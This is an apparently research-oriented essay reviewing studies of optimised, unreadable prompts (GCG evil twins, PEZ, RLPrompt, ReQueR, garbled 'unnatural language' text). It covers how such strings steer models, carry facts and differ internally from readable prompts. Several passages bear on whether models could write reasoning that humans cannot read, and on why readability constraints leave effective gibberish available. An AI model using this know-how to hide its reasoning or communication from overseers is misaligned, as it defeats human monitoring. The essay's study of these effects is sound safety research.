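| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? (14.0) | True□ Hay jy problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI (4.3) |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? (19.4) | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno (3.7) |
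| Give 5 examples of common family values. | Can you share examples of widely accepted family values? (9.0) | letzten bott Five examples ofecommon family valuesily (2.2) |

For the prompt about AI, the string is 9.7 nats better than GPT-4's suggestion, so it makes a typical document about 16,000 times more likely. But if the document has 200 tokens, the gain averages only about 0.05 nats per token, or a 5% increase in each token's probability.

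A reader who knew several languages could guess the requests behind some of these strings. The string about soil contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "Két", which is Hungarian for "two", while GPT-4's readable question leaves out the number. GPT-4 also dropped the "5" from the prompt about family values, and GCG recovered it as "Five". At least part of the strings' advantage probably comes from details that the readable paraphrases lost, and that a better paraphrase could have kept in plain English.

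### Why the original prompt always wins

The design limits what the study can show about readability. Vicuna wrote the documents in reply to the original prompt, so on average no other prompt can make them more likely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*)\big] - D(p^* \| p)$$

The best possible answer to all 100 searches is the original, readable prompt, because its divergence from itself is zero and a divergence is never negative. In the experiments, the original beat each alternative on at least 99% of the searches. The study shows that unreadable strings can beat readable paraphrases, but it can't show that they beat the best readable prompt.

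The paraphrases were also a modest baseline. GPT-4 had to guess them from the documents without measuring how likely each paraphrase made those documents, while GCG used such measurements at every step. Even so, GCG beat GPT-4's paraphrase on only 54% of the prompts with a cold start, compared with 92% with a warm start. Most of its advantage depended on starting with a readable draft and improving it.

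GPT-4's suggestions varied widely. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", three of its drafts had divergences of 6.3, 12.3 and 28.3. The cold-start string had a divergence of 7.5, which was better than two of the readable drafts but worse than the third. The readable prompts would have compared better if the researchers had measured all five drafts for each prompt and kept the best. GCG could do little to improve a draft that was already close to the original. For a question about the meaning of a saying, GPT-4's draft came within 1.2 nats of the original, and the warm-start search returned it unchanged.

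### The cost of fluency

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of making the strings more readable. One was a fluency penalty, which changes the quantity that the search maximises to

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(d_i \mid p) + \gamma \log P(p)$$

Here $P(p)$ is the model's probability for the prompt itself, and the weight $\gamma$ was 0.05. The unconstrained warm start beat the penalised one on 70% of the prompts. The two searches often began from different GPT-4 drafts, but the researchers picked the drafts at random, so this should add noise without favouring either search.

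It is tempting to conclude that readability costs likelihood, but the original prompts are readable and lose nothing. Because the original has a divergence of zero, the best prompt $p^\circ$ under the penalised objective must satisfy

$$D(p^* \| p^\circ) \le \gamma \, \big[\log P(p^\circ) - \log P(p^*)\big]$$

If the original prompt has a log-probability of −40 nats, the best penalised prompt with $\gamma = 0.05$ would be within 2 nats of the original, because no prompt can have a log-probability above zero. The penalised search ended 8.0 nats away for the prompt about family values and 26.7 nats away for "I started eating healthier", so it evidently missed much better solutions. A plausible reason is that GCG changes one token at a time. Getting from one fluent sentence to another usually takes several changes, and the intermediate versions are neither fluent nor effective.

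The penalty didn't make the strings readable either. With it, the string found for family values was "examplesT most families valuesetaips Activ". At a weight of 0.05, a token with a probability of 1 in 254,000 is penalised by only 0.6 nats, so a small improvement in the documents' likelihood can outweigh the penalty. The 70% figure comes from comparing very garbled strings with slightly less garbled ones.

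The other method removed every token that didn't appear in a body of English text, about 15,000 of the 32,000 in the vocabulary. The restricted search still beat the unrestricted warm start on 56% of the prompts, though that difference could easily be chance. So foreign scripts and strange symbols aren't necessary for the effect. The strings remained unreadable because fragments of English words can combine into nonsense. One prompt about eco-friendly cities became "conserplaninger eco'(friendly jak porei cities.,". A developer who banned unusual characters from a model's thoughts would remove one visible sign of unreadable text but leave many equally effective strings available.

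Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, found that a fluency penalty did almost no harm to accuracy in a different search. Their method, PEZ, keeps a list of adjustable vectors in place of tokens. At each step, it replaces every vector with the nearest real token, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the adjustable vectors. Many small updates can add up until the nearest token changes. With GPT-2 Large, prompts for classifying film reviews reached 88.1% accuracy both with and without the penalty. When the search had only two or four examples of each type of news article to learn from, the penalised prompts scored slightly higher, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

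The difference from the evil twins probably comes from the task. A classification prompt only has to move the model towards one of a few labels, which many strings can do, including some fluent ones, whereas an evil twin has to reproduce a whole distribution of long replies. But PEZ's fluency penalty was also very light, with a weight of 0.003 on the film reviews and 0.03 on the news articles, and Wen and colleagues note that many of the news prompts were still uninterpretable. Some were close to ordinary phrases, such as "Brian blog". Restricting the search to real tokens reduced accuracy more than asking for fluent ones did. On film reviews, vectors that didn't have to match any token reached 93.4%.

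### Comparisons on newer models

As *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes, many newer prompt optimisation methods search in natural language, for example by having a language model write and rank candidate prompts. These methods avoid unreadable strings, so direct comparisons of readable and unreadable strings on current models are uncommon.

In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to answer factual questions. They took 371 questions with known answers and searched for other prompts, ten tokens long for most methods, that would make the answers likely. In the evil-twins study, the readable prompt was the best by construction. Here it may not be, because the answers come from a dataset rather than from the model, and the model may give the correct answer a low probability even after a clear question.

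In this test, the strings found by unconstrained GCG gave the answers a markedly higher probability than the human questions did. The strings were gibberish, such as "Ich GraphQL'deki scoreboard racing driverFileNotFoundExceptioneastwstring" for a question about the winner of a motor race. This is better evidence than the evil twins that an unreadable string can make an answer more likely than a natural question does.

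This still doesn't show that the string beats every readable prompt. Unlike a model writing a thought, the search starts with the answer, so it can put hints in the string that a question wouldn't contain. For example, a string for the answer "Roger Federer" contained "Federawre". A readable prompt that simply stated the answer might have done even better than the string, but Nando Tezoh and colleagues didn't include one.

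They also ran three searches for more natural prompts. One was PEZ, which from random tokens made the answers about as likely as the human questions did, but with gibberish. The other two used the same objective, the log-probability of the answer plus the log-probability of the prompt:

$$\log P(a^* \mid p) + \log P(p)$$

One of these was GCG with the extra term. The other was a sampler that starts from a question drafted by a language model and proposes small edits using a language model's predictions. It accepts or rejects each edit at random, favouring those that improve the objective. Over a long run, it draws prompts in proportion to $P(a^* \mid p)\,P(p)$, which corresponds to a KL penalty with a weight of 1.

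The sampler produced readable but often clumsy questions, such as "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". They made the answers slightly less likely than the human questions did. A language model judged the sampler's question the most plausible of the candidates for 329 of the 371 answers.

With the same objective, GCG produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. When it started from a drafted question, its prompts became much more fluent, though the answers became less likely than after the human questions. Without the extra term, GCG's prompts were far less fluent than the human questions even when it started from a drafted question. Readability therefore depends on both the starting point and the objective.

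Like the sampler, a model that learns to write thoughts by reinforcement learning tries out text that comes from a language model. But its penalty may be much weaker, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the proposals. These experiments didn't run the sampler with a weight of 0.001, which would show whether proposals from a language model are enough to keep the text readable.

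*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) examines whether optimised prompts are uninterpretable. Nando Tezoh and colleagues summarise its finding as a mixture of language-like and non-linguistic tokens, which suggests that the prompts are only partly unreadable. The racing string fits this description, since "racing driver" is plainly relevant and "FileNotFoundException" is not.

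Unreadable text can also arise without a search. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) compares ordinary passages and summaries with BabelTele, a rewriting for models that is full of abbreviations and symbols. BabelTele has a much higher perplexity than either, but it is meant to preserve enough of the passage's content for a model to answer questions about it.

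## Unreadable prompts found by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also find unreadable prompts. RLPrompt, a method from Deng and colleagues, samples whole prompts and reinforces those that score well, just as reinforcement learning can sample and reinforce a model's thoughts. In its classification experiments, the score comes from a frozen model's output probabilities. This makes RLPrompt the closest precedent, among prompt-search methods, for training thoughts on a likelihood reward.

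### A small layer that writes five tokens

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the program that learns what to do. RLPrompt's policy learns which tokens to write. It consists of distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and a small new network just before the model's output. Training changes only the new network, which has about 3.1 million parameters.

To find a prompt for classifying film reviews, the policy samples two or five tokens, one at a time, without seeing any review. The program places this prompt after a review, followed by a gap. A second frozen model, RoBERTa-large, gives a probability to each word that could fill the gap, including one label word for each class, such as "great" for positive reviews and "terrible" for negative ones. The program turns these probabilities into a reward and updates the new network. Deng and colleagues used only 16 training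 examples per class to search for prompts, and another 16 to choose among those found.

Some reviews are easy to classify with almost any prompt, and others are hard with all of them. If the program compared raw rewards, a poor prompt tested on an easy review could beat a good prompt tested on a hard one. RLPrompt therefore normalises the reward for each input. For a prompt $p$ and an input $x$, it uses

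$$\frac{R(p, x) - \mathrm{mean}_{p'} R(p', x)}{\mathrm{sd}_{p'} R(p', x)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the prompts tried on that input. GRPO does the same thing with the thoughts sampled for one question. In tests on rewriting sentences, Deng and colleagues found this step crucial to the search's success.

Nothing in the basic method favours readable text. The untrained network needn't produce fluent samples at first, and there is no KL penalty towards a fluent model. The learning algorithm, soft Q-learning, instead adds a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens random. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, the ideal policy is

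$$P^*(p) \propto e^{R(p)/\alpha}$$

This is the formula for a KL-penalised model with the reference model's probability left out. A jumble and a sentence that earn the same reward are then equally probable, and there are far more jumbles than sentences.

### When one answer fits every input

The obvious reward would be the probability of the correct label, but, as Deng and colleagues warned, it can favour input-independent steering towards a single class. Their alternative starts from the gap between the probability of the correct label $c$ and that of the best wrong one:

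$$\mathrm{Gap}(p, x) = P(c \mid p, x) - \max_{c' \neq c} P(c' \mid p, x)$$

The multiplier is slightly larger for correct predictions:

$$R(p, x) = \begin{cases} 200 \cdot \mathrm{Gap}(p, x) & \text{if the prediction is correct} \\ 180 \cdot \mathrm{Gap}(p, x) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

An invented example with four equally common news topics illustrates the effect of the gap. A useless prompt gives each topic a probability of 0.25. A prompt that steers the model towards "sport" gives that topic 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, whatever the article says.

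| Average over the articles | Useless prompt | Steering prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right label | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0 | −0.48 |
| Log-probability of the right label (nats) | −1.39 | −3.46 |

The plain probability doesn't distinguish between the two prompts. That is probably enough to cause trouble early in a search, when most prompts are useless and a batch that happens to contain many sports articles makes the steering prompt look good. The gap and the log-probability both penalise confident mistakes, so they push the policy away from the steering prompt. With balanced answers, a plain-probability reward such as VeriFree's is therefore more exposed to this failure than a log-probability reward.

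With only two classes, using the gap gives no such protection. If the two label probabilities sum to one, the gap equals $2P(c \mid p, x) - 1$, so it ranks prompts exactly as the plain probability does. The larger multiplier for correct predictions slightly helps the steering prompt. A prompt that always gives "great" a probability of 0.99 would get an average reward of 9.8 before normalisation, compared with 0 for a prompt that leaves both labels at 0.5. But a prompt that gave 0.9 to the right label for nine reviews in ten, and 0.9 to the wrong one for the tenth, would get about 130. Once the policy has sampled a prompt that really helps, the steering prompt's reward is too low by comparison for training to favour it.

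### Accuracy with RoBERTa-large

The resulting prompts, often ungrammatical gibberish, beat the hand-written ones on all seven datasets:

| Dataset | Hand-written (% correct) | RLPrompt, five tokens (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 82.8 | 92.5 |
| Yelp (business reviews, two classes) | 83.0 | 95.1 |
| MR (film reviews, two classes) | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| CR (product reviews, two classes) | 79.6 | 89.5 |
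| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 34.9 | 41.4 |
| Yelp-5 (business reviews, five classes) | 42.1 | 44.8 |
| AG's News (four topics) | 76.9 | 80.2 |
| Average | 68.6 | 75.8 |

A prompt that always produced the same answer would be right about half the time on SST-2, so these strings can't work that way. They seem to prepare RoBERTa to judge a review, while the review itself determines the answer. This is still steering, because the string supplies no facts about the review.

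The hand-written prompts were a weak baseline. Deng and colleagues also tested readable prompts made of what they call strong words, and these reached 92.7% on SST-2. An emphatic word such as "absolutely" could help because it leads a reader to expect a verdict. A readable prompt can therefore match the gibberish on this dataset, although 92.7% is the best result from several readable prompts, while the gibberish prompts' 92.5% is an average over repeated searches.

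### Perplexity and performance in rewriting sentences

The search that found the prompt "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" used a different reward. GPT-2-xl, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rewrote Yelp reviews with the opposite sentiment, and other programs graded the rewritten sentences. The joint score multiplies each sentence's grades for preserved content, correct sentiment and fluency, then averages the products across sentences. The fluency grade is for the rewritten sentence, not the prompt.

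| | No constraint on the prompt | Fluent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity of the prompt | 254,000 | 82 |
| Content score | 72.1 | 52.4 |
| Joint score | 61.4 | 46.7 |

The three fluent prompts had joint scores of 46.0, 46.7 and 47.4, so their average isn't low because of one unusually bad prompt. One of the hand-written prompts scored 62.3, slightly more than the average for the gibberish, so the fluent prompts' low scores don't show that readable prompts are inherently worse at this task.

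The difference is probably due to how Deng and colleagues imposed fluency. At each position, the policy could choose only among the 20 tokens that GPT-2 considered most likely. This leaves at most $20^5$, or 3.2 million, five-token prompts, compared with $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ without the constraint. A good instruction for changing a review's sentiment may well need more than five tokens, or begin with a word outside GPT-2's top 20. The hand-written prompts were whole sentences and had neither restriction. The loss of 14.7 points is therefore due to this particular constraint, and a developer who used a similar rule to keep thoughts readable might lose a similar amount of performance unnecessarily.

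Deng and colleagues take the gibberish as a sign that language models don't necessarily use prompts according to human language patterns. The experiments show that a prompt can work without following those patterns, but not that unreadable prompts work better, since readable ones performed about as well on both tasks where a direct comparison is possible.

### Differences from training on thoughts

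RLPrompt shows that reinforcement learning can find useful gibberish without gradients through the model that reads it. However, written reasoning would have helped little in its experiments. Each prompt had at most five tokens and had to work for a whole task, and six of the seven datasets only require judging how favourable a review is, which takes few steps. The policy also had no KL penalty, and it did not start out fluent, whereas models trained to write thoughts usually do.

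The age of the models is a weaker objection. RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2019 and weren't trained to follow instructions, so a newer model might respond better to a plain request and gain less from gibberish. But Nando Tezoh and colleagues obtained strong effects from unreadable strings with Llama-3.2-1B. Deng and colleagues also found that their prompts kept much of their effect on other models, so they didn't depend on a quirk of one model. No published comparison repeats RLPrompt's search on a large current model, though, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

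### A language model that rewrites questions

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, used reinforcement learning to train a full language model to write input for other models. (They are not the team behind VeriFree.) In their system, ReQueR, this model is called the refiner and is based on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The refiner reads a question, thinks about how to rephrase it and writes a new version. A frozen model, the solver, reads only the new version, works through it and gives an answer. The refiner's reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty if the rewrite gives the answer away.

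Three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as solvers during training. If all eight rewrites of a question failed, the program moved the question to a stronger solver, and if all eight succeeded, it moved the question to a weaker one. This kept a mix of successes and failures in each group, which GRPO needs in order to learn. The refiner raised the smallest solver's average score on seven benchmarks from 31.8% to 39.0%. It also raised the average score of Llama-3.1-70B, which was not used in training, from 54.1% to 57.4%.

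The rewrites Zhou and colleagues published are plain English with some algebra. One question asked for the sum of all the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The refiner changed it to ask for the sum of the arithmetic series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. Finding 102 and 198 is the first step of the solution, so the rewrite solves part of the problem. For a question about powers of the imaginary unit $i$, the refiner added that they repeat every four exponents. Both additions are reasoning in the sense used here, because they supply steps or facts that any competent solver can use. The rewrites also helped models the refiner had never trained with, which fits this interpretation, but RLPrompt's gibberish transferred too, so transfer alone doesn't rule out steering.

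The evidence that the rewrites stay readable is good but incomplete. Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures on one mathematics benchmark by hand. In 85.2% of them the rewrite was sound but the problem was too hard for the solver, and in 10.9% the question depended on a diagram. Only 3.9% involved a poor rewrite, and the listed faults were excessive brevity or length, near-verbatim repetition and bad formatting, not gibberish. But the failures exclude the most important case, a garbled rewrite that led to the right answer. Zhou and colleagues also chose the published examples to illustrate useful strategies, and didn't measure the perplexity of the rewrites.

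### A likelihood gain used as a penalty

To detect leaked answers, a judge model computes the perplexity of the correct answer $a^*$ after the original question $x$ and after the rewrite $x'$. The refiner loses 1 point if the first is more than five times the second. Written out for an answer of $n$ tokens, the ratio is

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(a^* \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(a^* \mid x')} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\big[\log P(a^* \mid x') - \log P(a^* \mid x)\big]\right)$$

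The exponent is the gain in log-probability per token, the same quantity that a likelihood reward encourages. ReQueR penalises any gain above $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats per token. In the crates example, the working raised the probability of "408" from 0.04 to 0.80. If "408" alone were the answer, the ratio would be 20, above the limit of 5, and ReQueR would treat the working as a leak.

One of Zhou and colleagues' own tests is similar. It asks how many real roots an equation has, and the answer is 7. A rewrite that explained the total as 3 + 3 + 1 reduced the answer's perplexity from 35.8 to 1.8, so the penalty applied. Under a likelihood reward, the same sentence would have earned a high score.

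The penalty therefore also limits steering towards a particular answer. If an unreadable string made the correct answer much more likely straight away for both the solver and the judge, the refiner would lose as much as it gained. Training on a likelihood reward can't include this penalty, because it would cancel the reward. ReQueR still allows strings that have a smaller effect on the answer's likelihood, and strings that help the solver only by improving the working it writes before its answer.

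When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly and later declined. They attribute this to leaked answers, which help during training but harm performance when the refiner leaks a wrong answer to a new question. The shortcut they report is copying, and they do not mention gibberish. A refiner that can solve a problem itself can more easily state the answer than discover a string with an obscure effect on the solver.

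### Why the rewrites stay readable

The refiner started out fluent, and before the reinforcement learning Zhou and colleagues also trained it on 6,144 rewrites written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and curated by people. They instructed the refiner to write a question with the same meaning. Reinforcement learning alone raised average accuracy from 65.0% without rewriting to 67.7%, and training on the curated examples first raised it only slightly further, to 68.0%. Zhou and colleagues didn't report whether the rewrites from reinforcement learning alone were as readable as those from both stages.

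ReQueR's KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, was probably strong enough to discourage unreadable rewrites. When half of a group's rewrites succeed, dividing by the standard deviation makes a success score 2 points higher than a failure. A string that raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points would therefore gain 0.2 on average. If the penalty works in the standard way, 4 extra nats of improbability would cancel that gain. RLPrompt's unreadable prompts are about 40 nats less probable than its fluent ones.

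The run was also short. With 2,048 questions, eight rewrites of each and six passes through the data, the refiner produced about 98,000 rewrites. If each had 60 tokens, a token with a probability of 1 in 254,000 would have appeared about 23 times. Because each attempt is either right or wrong, a token that improved accuracy by 5 points would have to appear about 100 times before the standard error fell to the size of the benefit. A longer run could find odd tokens that this one was unlikely to detect.

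Using several solvers seems less important than one might expect, given that it should discourage strings that exploit one solver's quirks and fail with the others. Refiners trained with a single solver also helped stronger models they hadn't encountered, raising their average from 67.1% to between 69.7% and 70.0%, compared with 70.8% for the refiner trained with all three.

A more basic reason for the readability of ReQueR's rewrites is that the solver depends on them. It never sees the original question, so a rewrite that garbled a number or a condition would usually lead to a wrong answer. The refiner could still add a few strange tokens to an otherwise clear question, but it couldn't replace the question with them. RLPrompt places its string beside the review, so the string can be nonsense without hiding anything from RoBERTa. Most methods with likelihood rewards similarly let the scoring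 model read both the question and the thought, so the thought doesn't have to convey the question clearly. Viteri and colleagues hide the question from the scoring model, which puts their model's thoughts under the same pressure as ReQueR's rewrites.

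## What unreadable prompts do inside a model

Melamed and colleagues found that the string "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" could replace the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil." Such strings might work in one of two broad ways. The string may set off internal activity that has little to do with what its parts mean in ordinary text (the separate-route account). Or the model may read it as a badly garbled request and pick out "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", the Hungarian for "two" (the noisy-meaning account).

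The accounts predict different results if someone edits the string. If the model reads the string as a noisy request, changing "aerate soil" to "prune roses" should make it describe two ways to prune roses, and changing "két" to "három" should produce three. Deleting a fragment such as "Arga" should make little difference. If the string works by a separate route, editing the recognisable words should break the effect or change the reply unpredictably, and the odd fragments should matter just as much as those words.

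They also have different implications for the model's internal state. If this string works by a separate route, the state after it should resemble the states after other optimised strings, even ones about family values or star formation, more than the state after the plain request.

The surviving words are weak evidence for noisy meaning, because Melamed and colleagues often started their search from a readable draft by GPT-4. "Aerate soil" appears in GPT-4's question about gardens, so it may be left over from such a draft. "Ways" and "két" are better evidence because that question contains neither.

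### Units that respond to code and symbols

All the models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of units that become active when certain patterns occur in the text.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared the units that readable and unreadable prompts activate. They tested the open models OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b on the benchmark of facts used for AutoPrompt. For each category of fact, they collected human-written prompts, five-token strings from AutoPrompt, and sequences of five vectors that didn't have to match real tokens.

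The overlap in active units, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activity in any layer.

The strongest evidence for a separate route is that AutoPrompt strings that activated similar units to a human prompt were little more likely to give the same answers. In the smaller model, the correlation between activating similar units and giving the same answers was 0.66 for pairs of human prompts, but 0.01 for pairs of a human prompt and an AutoPrompt string. In the larger model, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.13.

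Kervadec and colleagues then picked out units that were often active for one kind of prompt, rarely active for the others, and influential on the output. In OPT-350m, the units for human prompts responded to words such as "why", "does" and "really", while those for AutoPrompt strings responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". In OPT-1.3b, the units for AutoPrompt strings also responded to many regular words, though rarely to grammatical ones, and the kinds of prompt overlapped more. The difference between kinds of prompt may therefore shrink in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Only four units in each model met the criteria for AutoPrompt strings, although looser criteria gave similar results.

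These differences are real, but noisy meaning could also produce them. AutoPrompt strings contain code fragments and stray symbols, so units that respond to code and symbols should become active however the model arrives at its answer. A comparison with human prompts full of typing errors and stray symbols would have helped, because those prompts would have had a known meaning despite the noise. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how units associated with punctuation help to retrieve a fact. They did establish that the effect depends on what a model has learned, because when they ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, the strings scored 0% in nearly every case.

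### Blocking the distinctive features

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* uses the evil-twin search to look for the same differences in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. It also includes a small model trained on children's stories, whose vocabulary consists of whole words. The strings found for this model therefore contain no word fragments, but they still make no sense. For example, the search turned "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." into a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom".

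For the two models with available training data, the optimised prompts used rarer tokens than the natural prompts. The suggested reason is that models learn rare tokens poorly, which may give these tokens a stronger influence on the search. This would support the idea that optimised prompts affect the model through a separate route from natural ones, since a poorly learned token has little ordinary meaning to contribute.

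The researchers also trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that use only a few of the numbers in the model's state, here taken at the prompt's last token. The probes separated optimised from natural prompts with high accuracy. That doesn't show that the model uses the difference, so the researchers set the most distinctive numbers to zero, one layer at a time, and checked how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed.

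The researchers expected this intervention to disrupt predictions more for optimised prompts than for natural ones. It disrupted predictions far more than zeroing random numbers did, but in most layers the effect was about the same for both kinds of prompt. If optimised prompts depended on a separate route through these features, blocking it should have affected them more. The model could still have a route spread across many features or several layers, which this intervention might miss.

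Another experiment tracked predictions through the network by converting the state after each layer into a distribution over next tokens and measuring the divergence between the optimised and natural versions. In models trained to follow instructions, the two distributions began close together, drifted apart in the middle layers and came sharply back together in the last few. This late convergence is less informative than it looks, because the search looks for strings whose final output matches the original's, and the researchers discarded strings with a divergence above 10 nats. The drift in the middle layers is more interesting. It is consistent with the optimised prompts reaching similar predictions by a separate route, but also with the model needing several layers to make sense of a garbled sentence.

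The probes hardly separated natural prompts from randomly generated ones, which is puzzling. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) mapped the final states of LLaMA-2, an open chat model, and found separate clusters for natural prompts, optimised prompts and strings of random tokens. If their map is right, the model treats optimised prompts differently from random tokens, but both accounts would predict that.

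### Keywords, fillers and the last token

Removing tokens one at a time gives more direct evidence about what a string's parts do. In the children's-story example, removing the final full stop changed the model's output by 14.8 nats for the natural sentence and 16.2 for the optimised string. Removing any other token from either had a much smaller effect. The full stop probably has its usual function in both, which is to make the model start a new sentence instead of continuing the old one.

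Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied this systematically in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence from Wikipedia, recorded how the model continued it, and used a version of GCG to find ten tokens that produced exactly the same continuation. The main results come from 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated the main experiments on five other models. The team includes all three researchers who studied separate activity in the OPT models.

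In 73% of the strings, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. Digits, symbols and code fragments made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of those that remained. Some of the strange text is therefore padding, which the search leaves in place because it has to fill ten positions. In the one model trained to follow instructions, only 27% of the strings had a token that could be deleted this way.

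The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. One string ended in "they", and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the last token and the first token of the continuation formed a pair about as common as those in ordinary text.

Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers. Their positions couldn't be left empty, but hundreds of unrelated tokens would work there. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The researchers also marked the tokens they thought were important, without knowing how many substitutes each had. Marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others,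 so a person can partly see which tokens matter.

A few replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". If unreadable prompts carried noisy meaning, swapping "aerate soil" with "prune roses" should have a similar effect. But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, and most had a strong effect on it. In the one-word cases, the replacement was closer in meaning to the new word in the continuation than to the old one 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

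The strings' effect also depends on the order of their tokens, not only on which keywords they contain. Shuffling the tokens destroyed the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place. This may be partly because shuffling separates the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split.

Natural prompts behaved in much the same way. The researchers could delete 61% of their tokens on average without changing the continuation, the last token again mattered most, and shuffling the remaining tokens was just as destructive. If a model ignores much of an ordinary sentence, a search can put almost anything in the ignored positions. On this view, the strings look alien because they lack the grammar and connecting words that people need but the model doesn't need for this task.

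The task was easy, though, because the continuations averaged only eight tokens, and a well-chosen last word can largely determine a continuation that short. The last token would probably explain much less about a string that had to make a long passage likely.

### Garbled text that carries facts

The clearest demonstration that unreadable text can carry specific information comes from Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They started from a readable text $S$, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. They then swapped tokens, in the manner of GCG, to find the string $x$ that made the original text most likely when two models $M$ received instructions $t$ to reconstruct it:

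$$\max_x \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

One original text was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The resulting string is full of code fragments and includes the passage "one !5! 14' starfish with". The full string still contains all three numbers, but a reader would struggle to tell what they refer to.

Duan and colleagues tested the strings on 100 short texts about invented companies and people, which the models couldn't have known about, and on 100 easy word problems. The questions themselves were in plain English. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that had no part in the search:

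| Form of the text | Invented facts (% correct) | Word problems (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54 | 27 |
| String from the search | 80 | 54 |

The strings must convey facts, because a general nudge could not give a model the number of starfish Carly collected. The search doubled accuracy on the word problems, so it also added something the shuffled words lacked. It probably restored some of the links between the numbers and the things they counted.

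Duan and colleagues propose that the model filters out the noise and then reassembles what is left. To test for filtering, they removed each token in turn and measured the change in the model's final state. Words from the original text generally mattered more than the added noise. The evidence for reassembly is weaker. As the model read the question, its state became more like the one produced by the original text, but some of this would happen anyway because the same question followed both versions. The researchers also converted intermediate states into words. For "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", this produced a repetitive list in which "Ruiz" did come before "receives" and "salary", but the list was far from a reconstructed sentence.

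In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions paired with good answers. They replaced the instructions with unreadable versions, after GPT-4 had shortened them, and left the answers readable. A judge preferred the resulting models' replies about half the time over those of models trained on the readable instructions. On a collection of standard tests, the average scores were:

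| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Unreadable | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| None | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

The smaller models did nearly as well with no instructions, so they evidently learned mostly from the answers. The largest model scored almost 12 points higher with the unreadable instructions than with none, which suggests that it used much of their content.

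Models can also get better at reading such text. After training on unreadable mathematics problems paired with readable working, four models solved an average of 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the readable versions. If the model that scores likelihood for a reward is also in training, it could learn to read a shorthand it would at first have found difficult.

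However, the method favours strings that keep a garbled form of the original meaning, because it starts from the original words and selects strings that a model can turn back into the original. When Duan and colleagues excluded those words, the results were much worse. The experiments show that unreadable text can carry facts, but a search that rewards only a likely answer does not have to preserve them.

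### The targets that are easiest to reach

Cherepanova and Zou searched for 20-token prompts that would make a chat model write a particular sentence. They started each search from a row of exclamation marks, so any meaningful tokens in the results came from the search. They took 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful statements. With Vicuna-7B, they succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences but only 35% of the email sentences.

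The search succeeded for 91% of targets of up to 10 tokens, but for less than 20% of those longer than 22. It also tended to succeed more often on the kinds of text that the models predicted better, although this pattern wasn't clear for individual sentences. For targets made of random tokens, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token prompt can carry up to $20 \ln 32{,}000 \approx 207$ nats of information, enough in principle to specify any random target of the same length. The low success rate for random targets therefore isn't due to a lack of capacity. The search evidently couldn't find a way to make the models decode that information. It was much better at finding prompts for sentences that the models were already fairly likely to produce.

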